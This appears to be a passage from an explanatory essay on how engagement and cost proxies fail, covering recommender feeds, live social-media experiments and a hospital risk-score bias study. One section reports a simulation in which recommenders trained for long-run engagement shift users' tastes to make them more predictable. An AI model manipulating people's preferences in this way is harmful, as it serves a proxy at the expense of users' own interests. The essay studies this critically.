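Users who know their own weaknesses may try to train the feed by refusing what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) worked out how much patience this takes. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's reflective self decides whether to play a recommendation, but the impulsive self decides how long to listen, and it listens longer to the singer. A service that maximises listening time will therefore favour the singer.

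The listener can turn those songs down until the service stops offering them, but this means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. If enough other listeners pull the service towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks ahead by more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

recommendations, where r is the reward from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener must look 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the figure is 10, so a temptation that is nearly as good as the real thing takes more foresight to resist. A listener with less foresight plays everything, and the service keeps recommending the singer.

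A "not interested" button helps because it lets the listener report a preference without refusing every song. If the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm ones, and pressing the button lowers the listener's payoff by 1, the listener needs to look ahead only 3.5 recommendations instead of 5. Shirali assumes that users know what they will enjoy and that the service knows their strategies, so real users may well find it harder.

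Users can also coordinate their ratings. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses groups that deliberately overrate items they want a system to promote. A platform that measures its success by total engagement does better with such a campaign than with honest ratings, so it has little reason to stop it.

### When tastes and posts change

What people see also affects what they do next, and the company then trains its system on that behaviour. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such feedback loops turn small early differences into large ones. In her main example, the MusicLab experiment, people evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs dominated, but their popularity varied widely between identical runs, and their quality, as measured in a control group,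 predicted their success poorly.

A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period also has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users who adapt their tastes to what they expect the feed to offer. Some tastes made the users more predictable, and therefore more profitable. The paper then scored each system's recommendations by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

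| System | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximises long-run engagement is the best of the three when judged by users' current tastes, which engagement reflects, but its recommendations have slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. It isn't obvious which judgement should count. People change their tastes for good reasons, and a feed that prevented this would be a poor one, so Carroll and colleagues also used the random feed as a rough guide to natural change. Their penalty largely prevented the shift in tastes. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-run system,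 which few companies would consider slight. They also chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate would show up, so the simulation shows that manipulation can happen, but not how often it does.

A feed can also fail to learn what people like. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that shows two items at a time. Everyone finds the popular items fairly good, while most people dislike the niche ones and a small minority love them. The service gets the most engagement by showing only popular items, but then it never learns which users love niche ones. If it instead gives one place to a niche item until the user's choices suggest they aren't interested, a patient company loses 0.12 per cent of engagement and average welfare rises by 53 per cent. Almost all of that gain goes to the minority, though, and the model assumes that the smaller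 this group is, the more each member loves niche items.

Creators also respond to the ranking, which makes this an adversarial Goodhart failure. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which each creator decides how much to invest in quality and in tricks such as clickbait. In the model, both raise engagement, tricks take less effort, and users leave if a post makes them worse off.

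Suppose that a post made with no effort is worth 1 to the user, that each unit of quality adds 1, that each unit of tricks subtracts 1, and that tricks take the creator no effort. If the service ranks posts by engagement, a creator gains by adding one unit of tricks, which reduces the user's benefit to 0. Any further tricks would drive the user away unless the creator first added quality, and the tricks then cancel the benefit of that quality. The user therefore gets nothing from whichever post wins. If the service picked posts at random, creators would add neither quality nor tricks, and the user would get 1.

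Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random selection whenever all users tolerate tricks equally and effortless posts have some positive value. When users differ in their tolerance, either can be better for them. If users vary enough, engagement ranking can even give the company less engagement than ranking by quality would.

The model also implies that better posts contain more tricks, because only a good post can include them without losing its readers. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users and found that angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is weak support for the model because they used likes to measure quality. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that anger attracts likes.

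*CHASE* (2026) simulates the adaptation with language models that rewrite documents over 20 rounds to get a higher rank from a ranking model. In six subject areas, the features associated with a high rank became less closely related to quality, as judged by a separate model. The ranking model never changed, so the decline came entirely from the rewriting.

### Costs to other people

Even if a company solved all of these problems and showed each person exactly what that person would choose on reflection, it could still harm other people. Some people would, on reflection, enjoy reading that cyclists should lose the vote. Such posts have high value for them and need not be moreish, but neither the formula for welfare nor the one for session length includes the harm to cyclists.

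Lerman argues that accurate predictions about individuals can together produce polarisation, because posts that provoke anger at a rival group hold people's attention, and users learn to write more of what gets a response. She proposes a mechanism but does not measure its effect, and she acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems. Even if her account of polarisation is wrong, a user's own satisfaction, however well a company measures it, does not account for the effects on other people.

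### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement have good replies. Watching a film takes two hours, while telling a survey that you like documentaries takes a second, and people may say so because they would like it to be true. Surveys also yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, as Kleinberg and colleagues accept. Their decision to count only what the reflective self wants is a moral judgement rather than an empirical finding. If someone unwinds with celebrity gossip but feels faintly guilty when asked about it, their behaviour may reflect what they want better than their survey answer does.

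A feed that people regret should eventually lose them, particularly if they pay a subscription. The two-selves model partly supports this, because users leave once their welfare would fall below zero. But a feed can keep users whose welfare is only zero, as the feed with the longest sessions did in the example above. A good rival service raises the minimum welfare needed to keep users, since it gives them something better to do with their time. It helps less if all of a user's friends are on the original service.

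Large-scale evidence also suggests that personalisation helps people find things they will watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) models viewing choices using data from two million American Netflix users. It estimates that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random, and by 4 per cent if it went back to matrix factorisation, the kind of personalisation it used a decade earlier. The model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment.

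They also investigated why someone to whom Netflix recommends a title is so much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no recommendation:

- 51 per cent of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them.
- 42 per cent arises because those people respond more strongly than others would to the recommendation.
- Only 7 per cent comes from the general effect of putting a title in front of anyone.

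These figures don't fit the popular picture of passive viewers who take whatever they are given.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. Over 60 days in early 2025, some subscribers had a frozen version of the recommender while others received every improvement. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. A system that pushed the same irresistible shows at everybody would have shifted viewing towards the biggest hits.

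All the researchers in both studies worked for Netflix, but the bigger problem is that the studies measured viewing. Better targeting makes people watch more, as both sides of the argument would predict. A system that was very good at finding people who can't resist a true-crime series would also score well on targeting. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the benefit to users. In the theory behind the field experiment, better recommendations can improve or worsen the average match between viewer and title, because they also draw in people who would otherwise have watched nothing.

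### Evidence that would settle it

Companies could test what the two sides disagree about. A company could ask people after a session how happy they were with the time they spent, and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the two-selves model, satisfaction among the longest sessions rises with length if span exceeds moreishness, and falls if moreishness is greater. The comparison would distinguish the two feeds whose session lengths followed the same pattern. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, since any time beyond that is a direct measure of moreishness.

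There are also behavioural tests for anyone who distrusts surveys. A company can insert a suggested break into the feed. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who were merely hooked will tend to leave. The company can also count how many people open the app. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people open the app, the change has probably made the feed harder to stop watching. If both numbers rise, the revealed-preference view looks right. Both sides ought to accept this evidence, because people make these choices when nothing on the screen is there to hook them. The answer will probably differ between services, and between science videos and celebrity gossip on the same service.

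The other gaps require different tests. To detect a shift in tastes, a company would have to run an experiment long enough for tastes to change, and compare the results with a group whose feed it did not optimise. Creators' responses to the ranking also affect the control group, as does damage to democratic politics, so the company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and wait for creators to adapt. Surveys of satisfied readers will not detect the harm to cyclists, so somebody has to collect data on the cyclists, including those who never open the app.

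## What have experiments on live social media feeds found?

Companies can experiment on their own users' feeds, but outside researchers have had to use other methods. Some compared two feeds that a service already offered. Others used browser software to rearrange posts before they reached the screen, and one team built its own feeds on Bluesky, whose open design allows this. The six main experiments all recruited Americans, and four ran during presidential election campaigns, so most of what they measured is political.

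Most of the results are in standard deviations. A change of 0.2 moves a case from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and a change of 0.03 moves it to about the 51st.

### What engagement ranking adds

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) let users switch between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one showing the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered audit, meaning the team published its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. For each of 806 users, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in the ranked feed, and the team used Twitter's data interface to collect the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the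 engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones.

| Users' ratings | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
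| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed, and among political tweets alone the difference was 0.75. Earlier researchers had noticed that angry tweets get more engagement, but that might only mean that people follow angry accounts. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one accounts for whom people follow.

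The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether engagement tracks stated preferences, meaning what users say they want. It did not for political tweets, because users liked the ranked ones less than those they would have seen in date order. Across all tweets, the ranked feed scored 0.06 higher than date order, a small improvement for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement for every tweet. Users presumably liked its non-political tweets more. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so the feed looked better when judged by engagement than by stated preference.

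Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether users come back. Readers instead reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions the team asked about.

The team then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how they made users feel about either side. Ranking by stated preference would therefore do little for the targets of ragebait. A variant that broke ties in favour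 of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility to opponents without showing users more tweets from their own side.

The study recorded immediate reactions to single tweets, and these may not last. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The simulated feed could draw on only twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could draw on a much larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side.

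### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether removing the ranking from people's feeds makes them feel better about their political opponents. The study ran with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 election. Meta recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm.

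People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed. Some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, which weakens the test because those services also rank by engagement.

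The team found no significant effect on affective polarisation (the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one), political knowledge or views on issues. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) reports that two companion experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other reducing content from like-minded sources, also found no significant effect on polarisation. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why. They suggested that three months may have been too short, or that the platforms may have existed for so long that removing the algorithm came too late to matter.

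Critics soon pointed out that the control group's feed had changed during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised Guess and colleagues for not reporting these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24 per cent in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the second half of the experiment.

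Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been only about 22 per cent lower than the chronological feed's. This correction may be too large, because the changes affected only part of the study. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case the changes reduced the share by more than 24 per cent. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthiness differently from Guess and colleagues. Facebook's usual ranking probably did still show people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the original 40.9 per cent.

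Frances Haugen, a whistleblower and former Facebook product manager, objected to the other half of the comparison, the chronological feed. She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined enormous groups, whose posts would flood any chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). A chronological feed in 2020 therefore differed from the feed people would have had if Facebook had never ranked posts.

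Both objections narrow the finding on attitudes, but neither overturns it. The experiment compared a temporarily cleaned-up algorithm with a chronological feed that years of ranking had already shaped.

The episode also exposed a weakness in research that depends on a company: Meta could change the product during the study, even though it could not censor the findings and the academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the emergency changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. Meta maintained that it had been forthcoming. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register hypotheses, and the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

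### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could only show what happens when people lose an algorithm they are used to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people gain one. In the summer of 2023 they recruited X users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. Random assignment therefore switched some people to the algorithmic feed and others away from it, and left two comparison groups on the feed they already used.

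Switching the algorithmic feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved a combined index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, including views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these views, and engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Neither change significantly affected affective polarisation, party allegiance or well-being.

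The raw percentages make the pattern easier to see.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress (average share) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Held a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

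On each of the political questions, everyone who had used the algorithm, whether for seven weeks or for years, gave similar answers, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. One would expect this if the algorithm changes people's views and the change persists. However, people had originally chosen their own feeds, so only the comparisons between the first two columns and between the last two are randomised.

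In browser recordings of about 270,000 posts from each feed, conservative posts were 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Political activists appeared 27 per cent more often in the algorithmic feed, and news organisations 58 per cent less often. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

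Whether a conservative shift is harmful depends on one's politics, but a feed that moved people towards liberal views would raise the same question of accountability. Users had not asked X to change their views on Ukraine. The experiment can't show whether X intended the shift or it was a by-product of optimising engagement. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, which is some evidence that the shift wasn't simply his doing.

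### Why "on" and "off" disagree

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. People who switched the algorithm on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. A test found that their chronological feeds, which they would have seen with the algorithm off, contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on.

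An invented example shows how this could hide the algorithm's influence. Suppose a user follows 40 accounts that post equally often, and 4 of them belong to activists. On a chronological feed, 10 per cent of posts come from activists. The algorithm raises this to 25 per cent, and the user likes some of the new posts enough to follow 6 more activists. If the user then switches the algorithm off, activists still supply about 22 per cent of the feed, because they now run 10 of the 46 accounts the user follows. An experimenter who tested only switching off would see a fall of 3 percentage points and conclude that the algorithm hardly mattered, even though switching it on had raised the share by 15.

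Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because three times as many people took part in the "off" comparison as in the "on" comparison. A better rival explanation is that the two comparisons involved different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more frequent users of X. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they could not adjust for a trait such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. An experiment could test this explanation by putting chronological users on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then returning a random half of them to their old feed. If the views of those who returned did not change back, differences between the groups could not be the reason for the asymmetry.

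If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the null result on Facebook and Instagram is weak evidence that ranking has no influence on opinion, since nearly everyone in that study had used an algorithmic feed for years. However, their explanation does not account for the result on affective polarisation, or how people feel about the opposing party. On X, this did not change even when people switched the algorithm on, so there was no effect that could persist after they switched it off. The experiments on the two platforms therefore differ in their results on views about policies and events, but both found no change in affective polarisation.

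### Re-ranking hostile posts

A chronological feed may be a poor test of how ranking affects partisan feeling. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, therefore left the algorithm running and changed only the position of certain posts. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension for ten days. As each feed loaded, a language model flagged posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the extension moved them up or down. According to The Decoder, participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction.

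*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that re-ranking feeds to show fewer hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, narrowing the gap between the parties by 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale from 0 to 100. People with the re-ranked feeds also spent a little less time on X and gave fewer likes, so the improvement came with some loss of engagement, the proxy goal.

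Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously. Their experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and covered 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The rest received one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
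- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took a position that readers would not expect.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, on topics that matched the user's interests.

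The team pooled all five for its main analysis, as it had planned. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on the thermometer. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year for decades in the United States, so the change is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of widening. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

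Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray's announcement is titled *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, though this was true only on X. The rise there suggests that X's ranking was not already the best possible for keeping people on the site, since outsiders improved on it by accident. Stray and colleagues admit they don't know why active time rose.

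People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. More news about politics may be unpleasant, and both rankings replaced or diluted posts that people had chosen to see. Add News was meant to increase knowledge of the news. It did not do so significantly, but it produced one of the two largest falls in polarisation, 0.044.

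The evidence for a fall in polarisation is weaker than the evidence for changes in experience and in time on X, because it passes only the 5 per cent significance level, while the others pass a stricter one. The study tested ten main outcomes. If the outcomes are independent and nothing really changed, ten tests at the 5 per cent level have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction, which adds some support, but the rankings share a control group, so chance differences in that group would shift every estimate together. The strongest support comes from Piccardi and colleagues, who found a similar effect with different participants.

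### Building the feeds from scratch on Bluesky

A company controlled the original ranking in all of these experiments, and the researchers could not see exactly how it worked. William Brady's team avoided this by writing all the rankings it compared. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democratic and Republican users of Bluesky received an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified extremity feed demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the design and main results.

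Engagement ranking amplified moral outrage and political content the most, by up to roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also led participants to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. But it did not significantly change what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. According to a published summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the team could rule out large effects on this behaviour but not small ones.

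After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This is close to a direct demonstration that engagement can be a poor proxy for what users enjoy. Stray and colleagues found the opposite, with supposedly healthier feeds making people's experiences slightly worse. The two results are compatible because Brady's alternative mostly showed people less from a small number of loud accounts, whereas the least popular of Stray's rankings showed them unfamiliar political material.

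Brady's engagement feed was an imitation of those on real platforms, which also use signals and filters that his team could not copy. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to X.

### Which gaps are real, and how big are they?

The clearest finding is that ranking by engagement on Twitter and Bluesky exposed people to more anger and hostility than listing posts by date did. These effects were the largest in this literature. The two teams used different methods, and neither needed the company's permission.

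The gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter is modest for political posts, at 0.18 standard deviations, and disappears for posts in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users profess. They attribute the mismatch between the two to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, a more accurate engagement predictor would not remove it.

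Effects on affective polarisation are much smaller than effects on exposure, and depend on what the researchers changed.

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Duration | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological instead of algorithmic | 3 months | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | No significant change |
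| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | 10 days | Down 2.1 points |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings, pooled | 6 months | Down 1.5 points |

Changing which political posts people see appears to affect how they feel about the other party, but replacing the whole algorithm with a chronological feed does not. Piccardi and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that chronological feeds are too diffuse a treatment. The null results also don't rule out a small effect, because the Facebook and Instagram study could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, roughly the size of the effect Stray and colleagues found.

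None of the experiments found that engagement ranking lowers general well-being. Gauthier and colleagues measured well-being when people switched X's algorithm on and off, and Stray and colleagues measured it under five alternative rankings. Neither team found a significant effect, though both could have missed a small one. The claim that engagement ranking makes American adults miserable therefore needs other evidence. None of the six experiments was designed to study teenagers, about whom critics make the most serious claims of harm.

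### Effects that short experiments miss

An average can hide a concentrated effect. If a feed pushed 3 per cent of its users one standard deviation towards hatred of the other party and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, the same as if every user had shifted by that imperceptible amount. The concentrated effect would be far more alarming. Such effects are quite plausible, since the top 5 per cent of participants on Bluesky produced 75 per cent of all engagement with toxic posts. Detecting them requires samples large enough to study the extremes. Even with 4,965 people, Gauthier and colleagues could not reliably test whether the effects differed between groups, though in their data the algorithm appeared to affect Republicans and independents and leave Democrats largely unaffected.

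These experiments may also be too short to detect slow effects. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for ten days and Stray and colleagues for six months, but most people have used these platforms for years. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so their experiment probably captured the lasting response. That argument is reasonable for habits like how long people scroll, but less convincing for attitudes that took decades to form.

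The hardest problem is that each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand scattered people, while their friends still had the old algorithm and politicians and journalists still wrote for it. In the Facebook study, even participants with chronological feeds saw posts that their friends had found through the ordinary ranking. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the Twitter audit. If users have learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm rewards them, the chronological feed is angrier too, and comparing the two feeds understates the algorithm's effect.

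*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials on individuals suit outcomes like a person's own mood but not society-wide ones like polarisation, because whatever changes for everyone also changes for the control group. Companies' own tests miss such changes for the same reason.

Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a platform adopted them for everyone. The rankings would then reach people on phones, where most social media use happens and which their extension could not reach. Less polarised people also tend to share less polarising posts, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. The point about phones is hard to dispute, but the prediction about creators is more doubtful, because a ranking that rewards posts for sounding compassionate or reasonable is also a proxy. Some creators would become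 more constructive, while others would only learn to sound that way. Nobody will know which response is more common until a platform tries such a ranking on all its users.

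## What goes wrong when the target is cost, risk or efficiency?

Hospitals record how ill their patients are, so one group of researchers was able to compare a proxy with something very close to the true goal for almost 50,000 people. Social media research lacks a similar record of how much each post benefited the person who read it.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

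The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. To find the patients with the greatest health needs, the hospital automatically selected those above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. But the developer had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

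Cost was a defensible target because sicker people cost more on average, insurers already have the figures, and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so in effect they had to be sicker to get the same help.

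Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. A more accurate cost model would not have helped, because it would have predicted the same shortfall in spending.

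Cost had tracked illness differently in the two groups before any system optimised it, so this was not quite a Goodhart failure, in which a measure stops tracking its target because it is optimised. Someone could have found the fault before any hospital used the software, though perhaps not with the usual checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure.

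Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would do worse with the second model. People have to choose between these labels, just as they have to choose the weights of a feed's signals.

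The study's more famous figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information no model could have had in advance, so the figure is better as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of what a new label would achieve.

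The researchers could find the fault because they had the model's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later health. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the hospital's sample and nearly 18 per cent of those selected, so someone who had only the list of selected patients, and didn't know how ill they were, might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. Patients who were not selected were in an even worse position, because they received no refusal and so had nothing to appeal.

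Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. However, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing models already in use.

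### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that such faults are typical of "predictive optimisation", their name for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and deciding how to treat the person on that basis. One example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, they concluded that the same flaws recur across such systems, are hard to fix with better technology, and cancel out the promised gains in accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws.

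Models often predict something other than what their users want to know. A court cares about crimes, but nobody has a complete record of who commits them, so a developer has to use a proxy such as arrests. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who commit the same offence, one in each, have different chances of appearing in the data. Medical spending is a similarly flawed measure of illness, because it also depends on how the health system treated the patient.

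A second gap lies between a good prediction and a good decision. The neediest patients may not be the ones who benefit most from extra care, although hospitals assume they are. Suppose patient A will spend 10 days in hospital next year without the programme and 9 with it, while patient B will spend 4 days without it and 1 with it. A model that predicts hospital days perfectly puts A first, although the programme would save A one day and B three. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a larger group that includes all four of these critics, argue that automated decision systems should therefore be understood as interventions, not only as predictions.

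People use poor proxies too. A judge may go by a defendant's manner, and a doctor may give more attention to patients who complain. The hospital study offers a little evidence on this, because doctors had the final say over many places. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those whom other rules would have chosen.

| Rule for filling the same number of places | Black share of those enrolled (%) |
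|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2 |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3 |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9 |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2 |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2 |

The doctors had more information about each patient than the score contained, yet the result was barely different from drawing lots among people with similar scores. That is discouraging for anyone relying on human review to catch a bad proxy. We can't tell from this how doctors would have chosen by themselves, because the score had already sorted their patients and administrative rules limited who could enrol.

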